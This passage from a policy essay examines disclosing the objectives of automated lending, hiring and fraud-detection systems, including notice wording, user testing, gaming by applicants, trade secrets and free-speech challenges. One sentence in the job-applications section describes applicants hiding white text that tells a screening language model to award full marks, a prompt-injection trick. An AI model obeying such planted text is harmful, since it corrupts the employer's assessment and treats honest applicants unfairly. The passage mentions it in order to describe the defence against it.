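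Conflict-of-interest research suggests that the lender should also state how its goal affects the decision. People can't allow for a motive without some idea of how it affects what someone does, and Loewenstein and colleagues think people who lack that idea may simply ignore the disclosure. If the lender writes only "We aim to make a profit", applicants won't be surprised and will have to work out for themselves what difference that aim made.

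Here is a vague notice for the applicant at 12% in the lending example, whom the loan-only lender refused:

> We use advanced data analysis to lend responsibly and meet our customers' needs. After careful assessment, we are unable to approve your application. The main reasons are your high debts relative to your income and your short credit history.

The applicant can check whether the lender has correct records of their debts and credit history. They can also pay off some debt or apply elsewhere, but they don't know how much debt they would need to pay off or what kind of lender to look for. They may also conclude from "lend responsibly" that the lender was protecting them from a loan they could not afford, although the lender gave no weight to their interests.

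A specific notice could read:

> We refused your application because we estimate a 12% chance that you would default, and we approve only applicants whose estimated chance is below 9.1%. Default means missing three monthly payments within a year. The main reasons for our estimate are your high debts relative to your income and your short credit history. We set the 9.1% limit by comparing what we would earn if you repaid this loan with what we would lose if you defaulted. We did not count any business you might bring us later, and a lender that does may accept a higher risk. We used this model and limit on December 1, 2026. Our public register entry gives more detail.

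This applicant can see that they missed the limit by 2.9 percentage points, so a modest change might be enough for approval. If their file shows three missed payments because of a bank's mistake, they know why the error matters and can send proof. They can also ask whether other lenders count future business, and the repeat-business lender would approve them. A consumer group that received a few of these letters could ask the lender why it ignores the value of a long relationship.

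The lender should include the sentence about other lenders only for applicants fairly close to its limit. Otherwise, an applicant at 25% would get the same hint, although both lenders in the example would refuse them, and a string of new applications can lower a credit score. It would be better if all lenders published their cutoffs and the definition of default behind them, so that applicants could compare lenders before applying again.

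The specific notice is also nearly three times as long as the vague one. If it has to be shorter, the lender could move the comparison of gains and losses to the register and keep the sentence about future business, because the applicant can act on it.

A notice about a language model should quote the deployer's instructions, as in the chatbot experiment, or at least summarize them closely. An employer might write: "We asked an AI model to score each application out of ten for sales experience and clear writing, and to subtract two points for any gap in employment of more than a year. We interviewed the 20 people with the highest scores." An applicant who took two years off to care for a parent would know at once to object to the two-point deduction.

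### Testing the text

A drafter should start with about a dozen people who have recently been refused credit. Each reads the notice aloud and explains it in their own words. These sessions cost little and can reveal misreadings, such as taking "12%" for an interest rate. The drafter then fixes the wording and runs a larger experiment.

It isn't enough to ask people whether they understood. In Schmude and colleagues' interviews, only one participant reported not understanding the system after hearing the explanations. But six felt they understood less than before, one of whom said the conversation had made them realize they didn't understand it. A low rating can therefore come from someone who has learned something, and a high one from someone who has not noticed what they are missing. The test should have questions with right answers:

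1. What does the lender's score predict? (Missed payments, the lender's profit, how long the person will remain a customer, or whether the application is truthful.)
2. Would the lender have approved someone with the same debts and a 10% estimate?
3. Another lender uses the same model but also counts future business. Is it more likely to approve this applicant, less likely, or equally likely?
4. The applicant has a letter proving that one missed payment on their file was a bank error. Could it help, and why?
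5. Does the notice show that the decision was lawful? (It does not, and a rise in wrong answers here would be a reason to change the text.)

The drafter should also give participants a task, such as reading short descriptions of four lenders' goals and limits and choosing which lender to try next. Participants should be able to reread the notice during the task, as a real applicant could.

Most people assume that a credit score predicts missed payments, so they would answer question 1 correctly without reading the notice. To prevent this, the drafter can prepare four versions of the materials, each with a different correct answer, and use them equally often. Someone who ignores the notice will then be right 25% of the time on average, whatever they assume.

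Participants should be randomly assigned to three groups. The first reads the specific notice. The second, the main comparison group, reads the vague notice, because a deployer would probably send that one if the rule allowed it. The third reads an ordinary letter with only the principal reasons, to show what people assume when nobody mentions an objective. A comparison group is essential because people misremember. In the chatbot experiment, 29.5% of those who saw no AI label later claimed to have seen one.

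The drafter should choose one main question and one main comparison before collecting any data. Suppose these are question 1 and the specific notice against the vague one, and that 40% of people answer correctly after the vague notice. (This is above 25% because the listed reasons give some readers a clue.) To detect a rise to 55%, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

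The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Recruiting 200 people per group, or 600 in all, would allow for dropouts. For a 90% chance of detection, the drafter would need about 230 complete answers per group.

If people who learn nothing from the notice are right 25% of the time, a result of 40% correct implies that about 20% of readers learned the target variable, and 55% implies that about 40% did. A rise of 15 points would therefore mean that the notice had doubled the number of people who knew what the score predicted, but most readers still would not know.

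If the notice passes, a lender could send it to a random half of the applicants it refuses and track how many get an error corrected or the decision reversed. This needs far more people because such outcomes are rare. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 refused applicants in each half, which is feasible for a large lender but probably not for a small one.

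## Whether people would use the disclosure to game the system

If the specific notice led a lender to reverse more refusals, some reversals might go to people who had learned to look like better risks without becoming more likely to repay. Deployers' fear of gaming deserves a serious answer, because such gaming can harm honest applicants.

Many scoring models rely on facts that tend to accompany a good outcome without causing it. These facts help predict the outcome only while people have no reason to fake them. Once one applicant discovers which facts raise a lender's scores, thousands of others can learn this from a website, and the software will keep giving higher scores for those facts long after a loan officer would have become suspicious. The lender then approves more people who default, and makes up the loss by charging everyone more or refusing more people.

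People have also gamed decisions about public benefits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on two cases. In Colombia, local officials learned the rule that decided who was eligible for a program, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In the other case, a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, and people then underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey to seem poorer. Neither case is evidence of what people would do if they learned only what a system predicts, because the Colombian officials knew the rule itself and the people in the television study could guess from the question what might count.

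### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who found out could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The school's predictions would then get worse, because the number of books would no longer be a good indicator of how well a child will do.

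Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and then each applicant can change their data. Applicants do so if approval is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. The decision-maker wants to judge people correctly on their original data, so it has to account for these changes when choosing the rule.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 180 points. Approval is worth $500 to each applicant, and each unearned point costs $50, perhaps in fees to a stranger who adds the applicant to an old credit card account. Anyone less than 10 points short then gains by gaming the score. An applicant at 172 can spend $400 to reach 180 and come out $100 ahead, but one at 165 would have to spend $750, which is more than approval is worth.

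A lender that expects this can raise its cutoff by 10 points:

| Applicant's true score | Cutoff 180, no gaming | Cutoff 180, with gaming | Cutoff 190, with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | Refuse | Approve; applicant spends $400 | Refuse |
| 183 | Approve | Approve | Approve; applicant spends $350 |
| 195 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The higher cutoff restores the decisions the lender wanted. (Someone at exactly 180 would only break even by buying points, so in practice the lender would set the cutoff just below 190.) But applicants who deserved approval all along pay for it. With one applicant at each whole score from 181 to 189, the group would spend $2,250 on meaningless points, and the lender would refuse anyone too honest to buy them. The lender loses nothing. As Björkegren and colleagues point out, a firm may be content with a system in which everyone wastes money on gaming,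 although society should not be.

Raising the cutoff also works badly when gaming costs some people less than others, because no single cutoff can both keep out undeserving applicants and admit all the deserving ones. If the cutoff is 190, applicants who pay $25 a point can afford to reach it with true scores as low as 171. Applicants who pay $100 a point and have true scores from 180 to 185 deserve the loan but don't get it, because reaching 190 would cost them at least as much as the loan is worth.

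Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design a nearly optimal rule when the effort or money needed to game it follows a fairly simple pattern, such as a fixed amount per point. On data about spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. They also proved that for more complicated patterns, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is generally hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve. A lender therefore can't always rely on computation to solve the problem, which gives the objection some force.

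Secrecy does not reliably prevent gaming either. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Uber drivers used online groups to find ways around the company's systems, and Uber had to keep closing the loopholes, according to research cited by Cofone and Strandburg. Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain the model when people learn to game it. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how this approach can fail, the model needed more than a thousand rounds of retraining to approach a stable rule.

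### What people need before they can game a system

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision systems in only a narrow range of situations, even when deployers disclose a lot. In their 2026 article they set out four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure can seriously increase gaming:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
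2. The disclosure concerns something about themselves that people can change to improve their chances.
3. Making the change costs less than a favorable decision is worth.
4. The change makes people look more deserving without making them so, and without correcting a mistake about them.

The attic full of books meets all four conditions. The second condition rules out many other cases. A parent in Allegheny County cannot change the public records behind the county's score. New York City has cited gaming as one reason for not explaining its school admissions lottery to parents, although the result depends partly on random numbers that no parent can change. The fourth condition rules out cases like Sallie Mae's, where borrowers who were reminded to check their credit scores made fewer late payments, which is what a lender would want.

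The choice of target variable fails the second condition. Cofone and Strandburg say that outsiders can't game the choice of a system's objective, because the designer alone makes it. An applicant who learns that a score predicts three missed payments can't make the lender predict something else. To raise the score dishonestly, the applicant would need to know which facts affect it and roughly by how much.

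| What the lender discloses | What it tells someone who wants to game the score |
|---|---|
| Target: "missing three monthly payments within a year" | Little beyond what most people already assume |
| Cutoff and the applicant's own estimate | How far they have to go, but not how to get there |
| Goal: "we count future business" | What kind of customer to resemble |
| Factors and their weights | What to change and how much each change is worth |

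US lenders already have to disclose some of the information in the last row. An applicant who wants to game the system can learn what to fake from "short credit history", but not from "this score predicts missed payments". A lender that sends out statements like the first every day can hardly claim that disclosing its model's objective would ruin the model.

Disclosing the cutoff is riskier because applicants can combine it with the reasons. In the example, knowing the cutoff would show an applicant at 172 that gaming is worthwhile and one at 165 that it is not. An applicant could also apply several times, changing one fact each time, and gradually work out the weights from how the estimate moves. A lender could make this harder by rounding the estimate and limiting how often it issues a new one. It could also disclose the cutoff as a range, such as 180 to 200. *Bayesian Strategic Classification*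 (2024) models this kind of partial disclosure, in which the decision-maker reveals a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Choosing the best set is NP-hard in general, so a drafter should aim for a reasonable range rather than a provably optimal one.

An applicant who learned that a lender counts future business might open a savings account and close it after getting the loan. The lender could respond by counting only accounts open for at least a year, which are harder to fake and probably a better sign of loyalty.

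Disclosing the target is riskier when it would surprise people. If a landlord disclosed that a tenant score predicts how long someone will stay, applicants would start saying they planned to stay for years. Surprising targets are also the ones honest applicants most need to know about. The landlord can still disclose the target safely by basing the score on records of past leases rather than on what applicants promise.

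### Judging a claim of gaming from the error profile

Cofone and Strandburg think regulators should not simply accept a deployer's claim that disclosure would lead to gaming. The deployer may want to hide a careless or biased system, and it can claim trade secrecy for the same purpose. They would have regulators first require the deployer to publish the system's error profile, which doesn't help anyone game the system, and then use the profile to judge the claim about gaming.

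If the system makes few errors of either kind, gaming is probably difficult. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. Someone who has volunteered for 10 hours a week for five years is very likely to be devoted, and hardly anyone else would do it just to get the job. Volunteering for 10 hours once is easy to do just for the job, but it is poor evidence of devotion even without disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore presume that an accurate system is safe to disclose unless the deployer can explain why its accuracy is unusually fragile.

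They see even less reason for secrecy when a system wrongly approves and wrongly refuses many people. Someone who learns how to change its decision may well be avoiding a wrong refusal, and the public needs to know that the system works poorly.

Systems of moderate quality are the hardest to judge. People can game them, but they also wrongly refuse enough people that disclosure would help many. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are about equally common, the deployer should have to explain why it expects disclosure to lead to more gaming than correction of wrong refusals. If wrong approvals are much more common, a deployer that says it fears gaming is being inconsistent, because it already tolerates the kind of error that gaming produces. If wrong refusals are much more common, the fear is more believable, but more people also have a wrong refusal to correct.

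When a system's errors mainly affect a disadvantaged group, Cofone and Strandburg would accept some gaming in return for accountability. If better-off people might exploit the disclosure, the deployer could show the easily gamed details to an oversight body alone. They concede that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best one available.

One weakness of the test is that an error profile depends on what counts as an error. The health program's algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so it could have passed a test that measured errors in predicting cost. Cofone and Strandburg want to measure errors against the decision society would ideally make, but deployers often have data only on the target they chose. A regulator should therefore require deployers to publish the target alongside the error profile.

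The other weakness is that a deployer usually measures its errors while the system is still secret. The number of books at home might predict success quite well until parents learn that it counts. Cofone and Strandburg regard such fragile connections as rare, which seems right for income or a long payment history. That assumption is less safe for models that use phone or browsing data, where many patterns may be incidental. The complexity of these models offers some protection, since a person trying to game one might have to change dozens of habits at once. A deployer that discloses such a model should measure its errors again a few months later.

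The error profile also raises the question of who deserves approval. Suppose the applicant at 12% used a trick to gain a few points and got a loan from the loan-only lender. That lender would call it gaming, but the repeat-business lender would have approved the same person without the trick. Applying the fourth condition to this applicant therefore requires knowing the lender's goal.

### When openness makes decisions more accurate

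Secrecy can cause errors. Suppose the lender in the points example raises its cutoff to 190 because it expects applicants to buy points, but keeps the new cutoff secret. An applicant at 183 who believes that 180 is enough will buy nothing, and the lender will refuse someone it wanted to approve. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity". They prove that secrecy increases error under certain conditions, including some in which applicants underestimate the cutoff.

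If nobody knew the rule, the lender could leave its cutoff at 180 and avoid the problem. But rules often leak to some people and not others. The lender then has to choose between a low cutoff that lets in the well informed and a high one that shuts out deserving people who do not know the rule.

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), later published in *Management Science*, identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from making its algorithm transparent. In some cases the algorithm even predicts better. Björkegren and colleagues explain that this can happen when the people a decision-maker wants to approve can change their behavior more easily than others can. Suppose a reliable applicant and an unreliable one both have 178 points, and the lender announces that approval requires 190 and that regular saving earns extra points. If each point costs the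 reliable applicant $25 in effort and the unreliable one $100, the 12 points they need will cost $300 and $1,200. Only the reliable applicant will earn them, so the lender can tell the two apart.

Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, reaches the opposite result for algorithms that learn from customers who adapt to them. In this model, a firm does better if customers can't see the algorithm's inputs, because it can then learn the policy that maximizes its long-run profit. Hiding the inputs may not be best for the customers. The theoretical results depend heavily on their assumptions, and they concern disclosure of the algorithm or its inputs, so they are weak evidence about disclosing the target alone.

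### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

The most useful experiment comes from Kenya, where about 27% of adults had an outstanding digital credit loan in 2018. The lending apps judge people partly by how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned to adjust their behavior in response. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan.

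Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app and gave it to 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. The app recorded many things, including when people called or texted, but not what they said. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead.

In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behavior, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid them to change one habit, for example with three shillings for each text they sent. The researchers used their responses to estimate how hard each habit was to fake. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier than incoming ones. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as a person at the 10th, so the points example is realistic in treating gaming as easier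 for some people than for others.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them from their phone use as, for instance, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the classification rule. When participants knew the details, standard models predicted 23% less well on average. Models that the researchers had built to give less weight to easily faked habits predicted only about 8% less well. A deployer that had to disclose its rule could switch to these models, so the researchers estimated that full disclosure would reduce predictive performance by less than 8% in this setting.

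Participants knew from the offer that the app's target was high earners, even if they knew nothing else about the model. The losses of 23% and 8% therefore resulted from disclosing the rule to people who already knew what it predicted. A drafter who wants to disclose only the target can treat them as a warning about disclosing the rule as well. They do not show how much would be lost by disclosing the target, since measuring that would require a group of people who were trying to win the reward without knowing what it was for.

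The income model was also very weak, with 12 phone habits explaining only about 2% of the differences in people's incomes. A lender with reliable records of income and repayment would have a model that is harder to game. But real borrowers have more to gain than $10 and longer to learn, though the researchers tried to allow for this by discussing with participants how to change each type of behavior. The figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, so anyone quoting them should check them against the current version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

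### Job applications and language models

Disclosure is riskier when a language model screens job applications, because the employer's instructions contain the information an applicant needs to game the system. The employer in the earlier sample notice rewards sales experience and subtracts two points for a long gap in employment. An applicant who knew this in advance could stretch the dates of an old job to cover a gap, and would lose nothing unless the employer checked.

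Other responses to the same notice would be harmless or even helpful. An applicant who had left out two summers of shop work could add them, giving the employer more accurate information. An applicant who hides a two-year gap spent caring for a parent is harder to classify. Cofone and Strandburg consider removing signs of gender from a résumé that a biased system would mark down to be correcting an error. Hiding the gap might also correct an error if it has no bearing on the job, but an employer can reasonably object to false dates whatever the reason.

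Applicants can also ask another language model to write the cover letter. If the job involves writing, this may conceal the ability the employer wanted to assess. Keeping the criteria secret would prevent little of this, because people hardly need a notice to know that employers like clear letters. Secrecy would also do little to stop an applicant from hiding a line of white text that tells the model to give full marks, since the trick doesn't depend on knowing the criteria. The employer has to defend against it by removing hidden text before the model reads the file.

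An employer could publish its criteria before people apply and disclose the exact deductions only when it sends the decision. A rejected applicant could still object to the two-point penalty, although people would eventually share the details online. The employer could also check dates for the 20 people it plans to interview and rely more on a supervised work sample than on the letter.

An employer could also measure the damage from gaming by showing the criteria to a random half of applicants, then giving everyone it interviews the same supervised sales exercise. If those who saw the criteria do about as well as the others, disclosure has not led the employer to interview many more people who only looked good on paper.

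### Fraud detection

Disclosing a system's target can help people game it when they are trying to avoid detection. Suppose a bank discloses that its model predicts whether a customer will report a card payment as stolen within 60 days. A thief would learn that the model is not designed to catch thefts that victims notice later, and could choose victims who rarely check their statements. If a tax authority disclosed that it selects returns for audit by predicting undeclared rent, people with undeclared cash wages would feel safer.

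A thief who knows a fraud model's target still can't change it, but can commit the kinds of fraud it leaves out. A model that predicts repayment is much harder to game this way, because a borrower who makes every payment has done what the lender wanted. A fraud model learns only from frauds that someone caught and recorded, so its target differs more from what the bank cares about. Organized fraudsters can also easily make many attempts and compare the results.

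Cofone and Strandburg give a similar example of an accurate system that disclosure would ruin. If only gang members use a certain hideout, the police can identify them almost perfectly by watching the door, until the gang finds out and moves. The gang can change hideouts whenever it likes, but a borrower can't easily get a good payment record without paying.

People wrongly accused of fraud still need some explanation, as Uber drivers did when the company deactivated their accounts. A reasonable rule would let the deployer withhold the exact target from the public but require it to tell the affected person that it suspects fraud and what conduct it suspects. A regulator or court would receive the full definition of the target. The deployer should also have to show that people could escape detection if they knew the target. Otherwise a lender could call its ordinary credit score a fraud check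 and avoid disclosing what it predicts.

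## Trade secrets and compelled speech

A deployer that can't show that disclosure would lead to gaming may argue instead that its objective is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg cite research that found companies labeling embarrassing information "confidential" to stall requests for it. Some trade secret claims are genuine, though. If disclosure lets rivals copy an expensive design for free, companies may invest less in new ones. In the United States, a disclosure rule must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make private companies publish statements.

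### Four steps for a secrecy claim

A rule could put every claim of secrecy through the same procedure:

1. The deployer names the exact item it wants to withhold, such as "the 9.1% cutoff".
2. It shows that this item meets the legal definition of a trade secret.
3. A regulator or court weighs the harm that disclosure would do to the deployer against the affected person's need for the item.
4. The regulator or court orders full disclosure, partial disclosure (such as a range) or confidential disclosure to someone who can check the item.

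Deployers tend not to specify which parts of a scoring method are secret. A claim that "our scoring method" is secret covers the target variable, the cutoff, the weights and the source code, so a good reason to protect the code ends up protecting the rest too. Deployers should have to identify each item they claim is secret and disclose everything else on time. Otherwise a dispute over the cutoff could delay a sentence describing the target, which nobody has a good reason to withhold.

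### Whether an objective meets the definition

EU Directive 2016/943 defines a trade secret as information that meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

| Item | Do others in the trade lack it? | Is it valuable because it is secret? |
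|---|---|---|
| Target: "missing three monthly payments within a year" | Hardly | Very little |
| Unusual target, such as long-run profit | Perhaps | Possibly |
| Current cutoff | Usually | Somewhat |
| Goal in general terms: "we count future business" | They can often guess | Very little |
| Detailed commercial plan behind the goal | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary target variable has the weakest claim to trade secret protection. FICO and VantageScore, which produce the most common US credit scores, say publicly that their general-purpose scores predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. A lender that conceals a similar target is hiding what its rivals already know. Even if the exact definition were new to them, they would need thousands of loan records and a good model to use it.

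A company has a stronger case for keeping an unusual target secret. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the UK lender they studied could have earned far more by predicting long-run profit. A lender that discovered this first would have good reason not to tell its competitors, but it could still lose trade secret protection by advertising its target. Eightfold's marketing, as quoted in the complaint against the company, describes the hiring outcomes in its training data, so Eightfold could hardly claim that part of its design is secret.

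The cutoff has a better claim to trade secret protection. Outsiders seldom know it, and a rival could calculate from a 9.1% cutoff that the lender's ratio of losses to gains is ten to one, which reveals something about its margins. But the cutoff is specific to the lender's model, so a rival whose model puts the same applicant at 7% can't simply adopt it. It also becomes outdated as soon as the lender changes it.

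Partial disclosure works well here. If the lender wrote "between 8% and 10%", a rival could infer only that the ratio was between 9 and 11.5. The applicant at 12% would still learn that they had missed by two to four percentage points. The lender could publish the exact figure six months later.

A notice can state the deployer's general goal and doesn't need to detail the strategy behind it. Nobody is surprised that a lender wants profit or repeat business, but a competitor could gain a great deal from learning that the lender plans to lose money on borrowers under 25 for two years in order to sell them mortgages later.

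Suppose a lender selects customers who are likely to pay a lot in late fees. Many of them would leave if they found out, so the lender could argue that this goal meets the definition of a trade secret because it has commercial value from being secret. On that reading, objectives that look worse would have a stronger claim to protection. A drafter can prevent this by counting only the value that comes from competitors being unable to use the information, not the value of hiding it from customers.

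A hiring company's instructions to a language model may have the strongest claim to trade secret protection, because a rival could paste them into its own product. The applicant mostly needs to know the criteria and any deductions, so the company could disclose those and keep the full text secret, including the examples and phrasing that took months to refine.

### Who decides under the GDPR

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy when CK asked about her credit score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a controller making this claim must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then balances the interests of both sides and decides whether the person may see all or part of the information, but no more than they need to exercise their rights effectively. The judges also repeated the GDPR's introductory text, which says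 that the result should not be a refusal to provide any information.

Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because EU law requires case-by-case balancing and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

This could also restrict a drafter who favors disclosure. If a national law declared that secrecy never protects a target variable, a company could object that this, too, fixes the result in advance. It would be safer to presume that the target is not secret and let the company rebut that with evidence. The EU's own legislators would have more freedom.

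The ruling leaves open whether a company must go to the authority each time it withholds something or only after the person complains. The second reading seems more practical, since a large lender might refuse thousands of people a month, but it means that people like CK must complain before the authority reviews anything. A deployer usually applies the same objective to all its applicants, so a rule could require it to submit its trade secret claim once, within 30 days of first withholding the item, and apply the resulting decision to all of them.

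Regulators already owe a duty of professional secrecy. Directive 2016/943 describes how courts can handle secret documents in trade secret cases. A judge can restrict access to them to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers, then publish a version of the judgment without the secrets. A drafter could copy this arrangement for data protection cases like CK's, which are not trade secret cases. It suits the calculations behind a cutoff, but it would do little for an applicant who wants to know which lender to try next, because someone who learns the cutoff under a duty of confidence can't compare it with other people's letters.

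### Secret scores in American courts

Two well-known American cases concern public bodies that relied on a company's secret algorithm. In one, Houston's school district evaluated teachers by using software from the company SAS to estimate how much each had raised students' test scores. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings. SAS kept its calculations secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a rating.

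In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not order SAS to publish anything. If a secret algorithm prevents a fair process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the trade secrets protected. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

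In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that someone will commit another crime, even though its developer would not reveal how it weighed the factors. The judge had seen the score before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The court allowed this partly because the score had not determined the sentence and Loomis could check much of the information that went into it.

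The Wisconsin judges required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings. One is that the developer's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how the factors are weighed. Another is that COMPAS was designed to help prison officials with treatment, supervision and parole, not judges with sentencing. The second warning discloses something about the system's purpose, and the developer's trade secrets did not prevent this disclosure.

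In both cases the general aim was public and the dispute was about the calculation, so the cases give a deployer little support for withholding its target variable. Both also rest on the constitutional right to due process, which binds governments but not private lenders or employers. A public agency can avoid the conflict by buying only from developers that agree in the contract to let it disclose the objective.

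### Disclosure that the law requires

Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret by improper means such as theft or bribery, or revealing it in breach of a duty. A lender that publishes its own cutoff because a statute requires it has done neither, though a company may suggest that a disclosure rule would force someone to steal its secrets. The EU directive treats disclosure as lawful when EU or national law requires it. A deployer that reveals its developer's target faces more legal risk, because it may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The rule should state that no contract can prevent a required disclosure.

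American companies have a better argument under the Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property, and that the government might have to pay if it revealed data it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed the government to disclose it. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have led to publication of each cigarette brand's ingredients.

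xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used this argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026), it objected to revealing "fiercely protected" secrets without compensation. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* takes the ruling to mean that a company needs specific evidence of harm to its secrets, which is also what the second step of the procedure would demand. A cigarette recipe is easy to copy. "Missing three payments" is not a recipe, and a rule that gives companies a year's notice would weaken the claim further.

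### The exemptions in Colorado and California

Colorado's new act doesn't require a deployer to disclose a trade secret in its notices. A deployer that withholds something on this ground only has to notify the consumer, and a developer that withholds information from a deployer only has to notify the deployer. The deployer doesn't have to identify what it withheld or give evidence that it is a trade secret, and the act's notice provisions don't require anyone to rule on the claim.

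The act also borrows its definition from Colorado's trade secret statute, which covers confidential business or financial information that is secret and has value. Unlike the EU definition, it does not explicitly require the value to come from the secrecy. A lender's cutoff would probably qualify, and so might its plans for repeat business. Colorado's previous AI act had at least one confidential channel, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025). The attorney general could have demanded a developer's documents, which would have been exempt from the public records law, with the developer marking any trade secrets. The new act requires companies to keep records for three years, and the attorney general could presumably request them in an investigation.

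California's regulations likewise let a business omit trade secrets from the notice before a decision and the answer to a later request. Their definition is narrower, since the information must have economic value because others don't know it. An ordinary target variable should fail that test. But the business applies the test first, and an applicant who receives an incomplete answer has no easy way to challenge it.

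### When the government can make a company speak

Even if an objective is not a trade secret, an American company can argue that the First Amendment protects its right not to state it. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
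|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | That the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | That the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

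Courts uphold most disclosure laws under the first test but few under the third. The first test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that such ads mention those costs.

Judges disagree about how far that decision reaches. Many apply it to any factual disclosure about a product, including the country a piece of meat came from. Others would confine it to correcting deception. Even on the narrow view, a notice of the system's objective is partly defensible if the deployer has created a false impression, for example by writing "we lend responsibly" when it sets the limit without weighing the borrower's interests. The drafter's experiment to test the notice could also give the state evidence of a misunderstanding to correct, if it shows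 that most people who read the vague letter are wrong about what the score predicts.

The requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to satisfy. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a notice California required in pregnancy centers because abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts have since blocked cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk.

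### The challenges so far

New York requires businesses to tell customers "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when that is true. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the requirement in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), calling the disclosure a "misleading and ominous warning" about a practice that often saves customers money. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* (2025) reports that he found the disclosure factual.

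The retailers appealed. The state replied that the retailers are free to add their own explanation of how they set prices, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

In August 2026 the same appeals court struck down a New York City law that required delivery apps to share customers' names and addresses with restaurants. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the apps had to disclose information about their customers, "not simply information about services they provide". A lender's target and cutoff are information about its own service, so this distinction favors a notice that discloses the system's objective.

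*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows what a disclosure law should avoid. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges seemed willing to let a state require companies to disclose their existing policies. The judges objected to making companies address divisive topics that the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025 and gave up the disputed requirements. But Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge rejected X's challenge to a similar law in New York.

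xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its earlier AI act. The company made a First Amendment claim, which included an objection to the act's disclosure duties, along with claims about interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit, but Jenner &amp; Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes its complaint as resting on equal protection. Colorado then replaced the act, dropping many of the duties that xAI had attacked.

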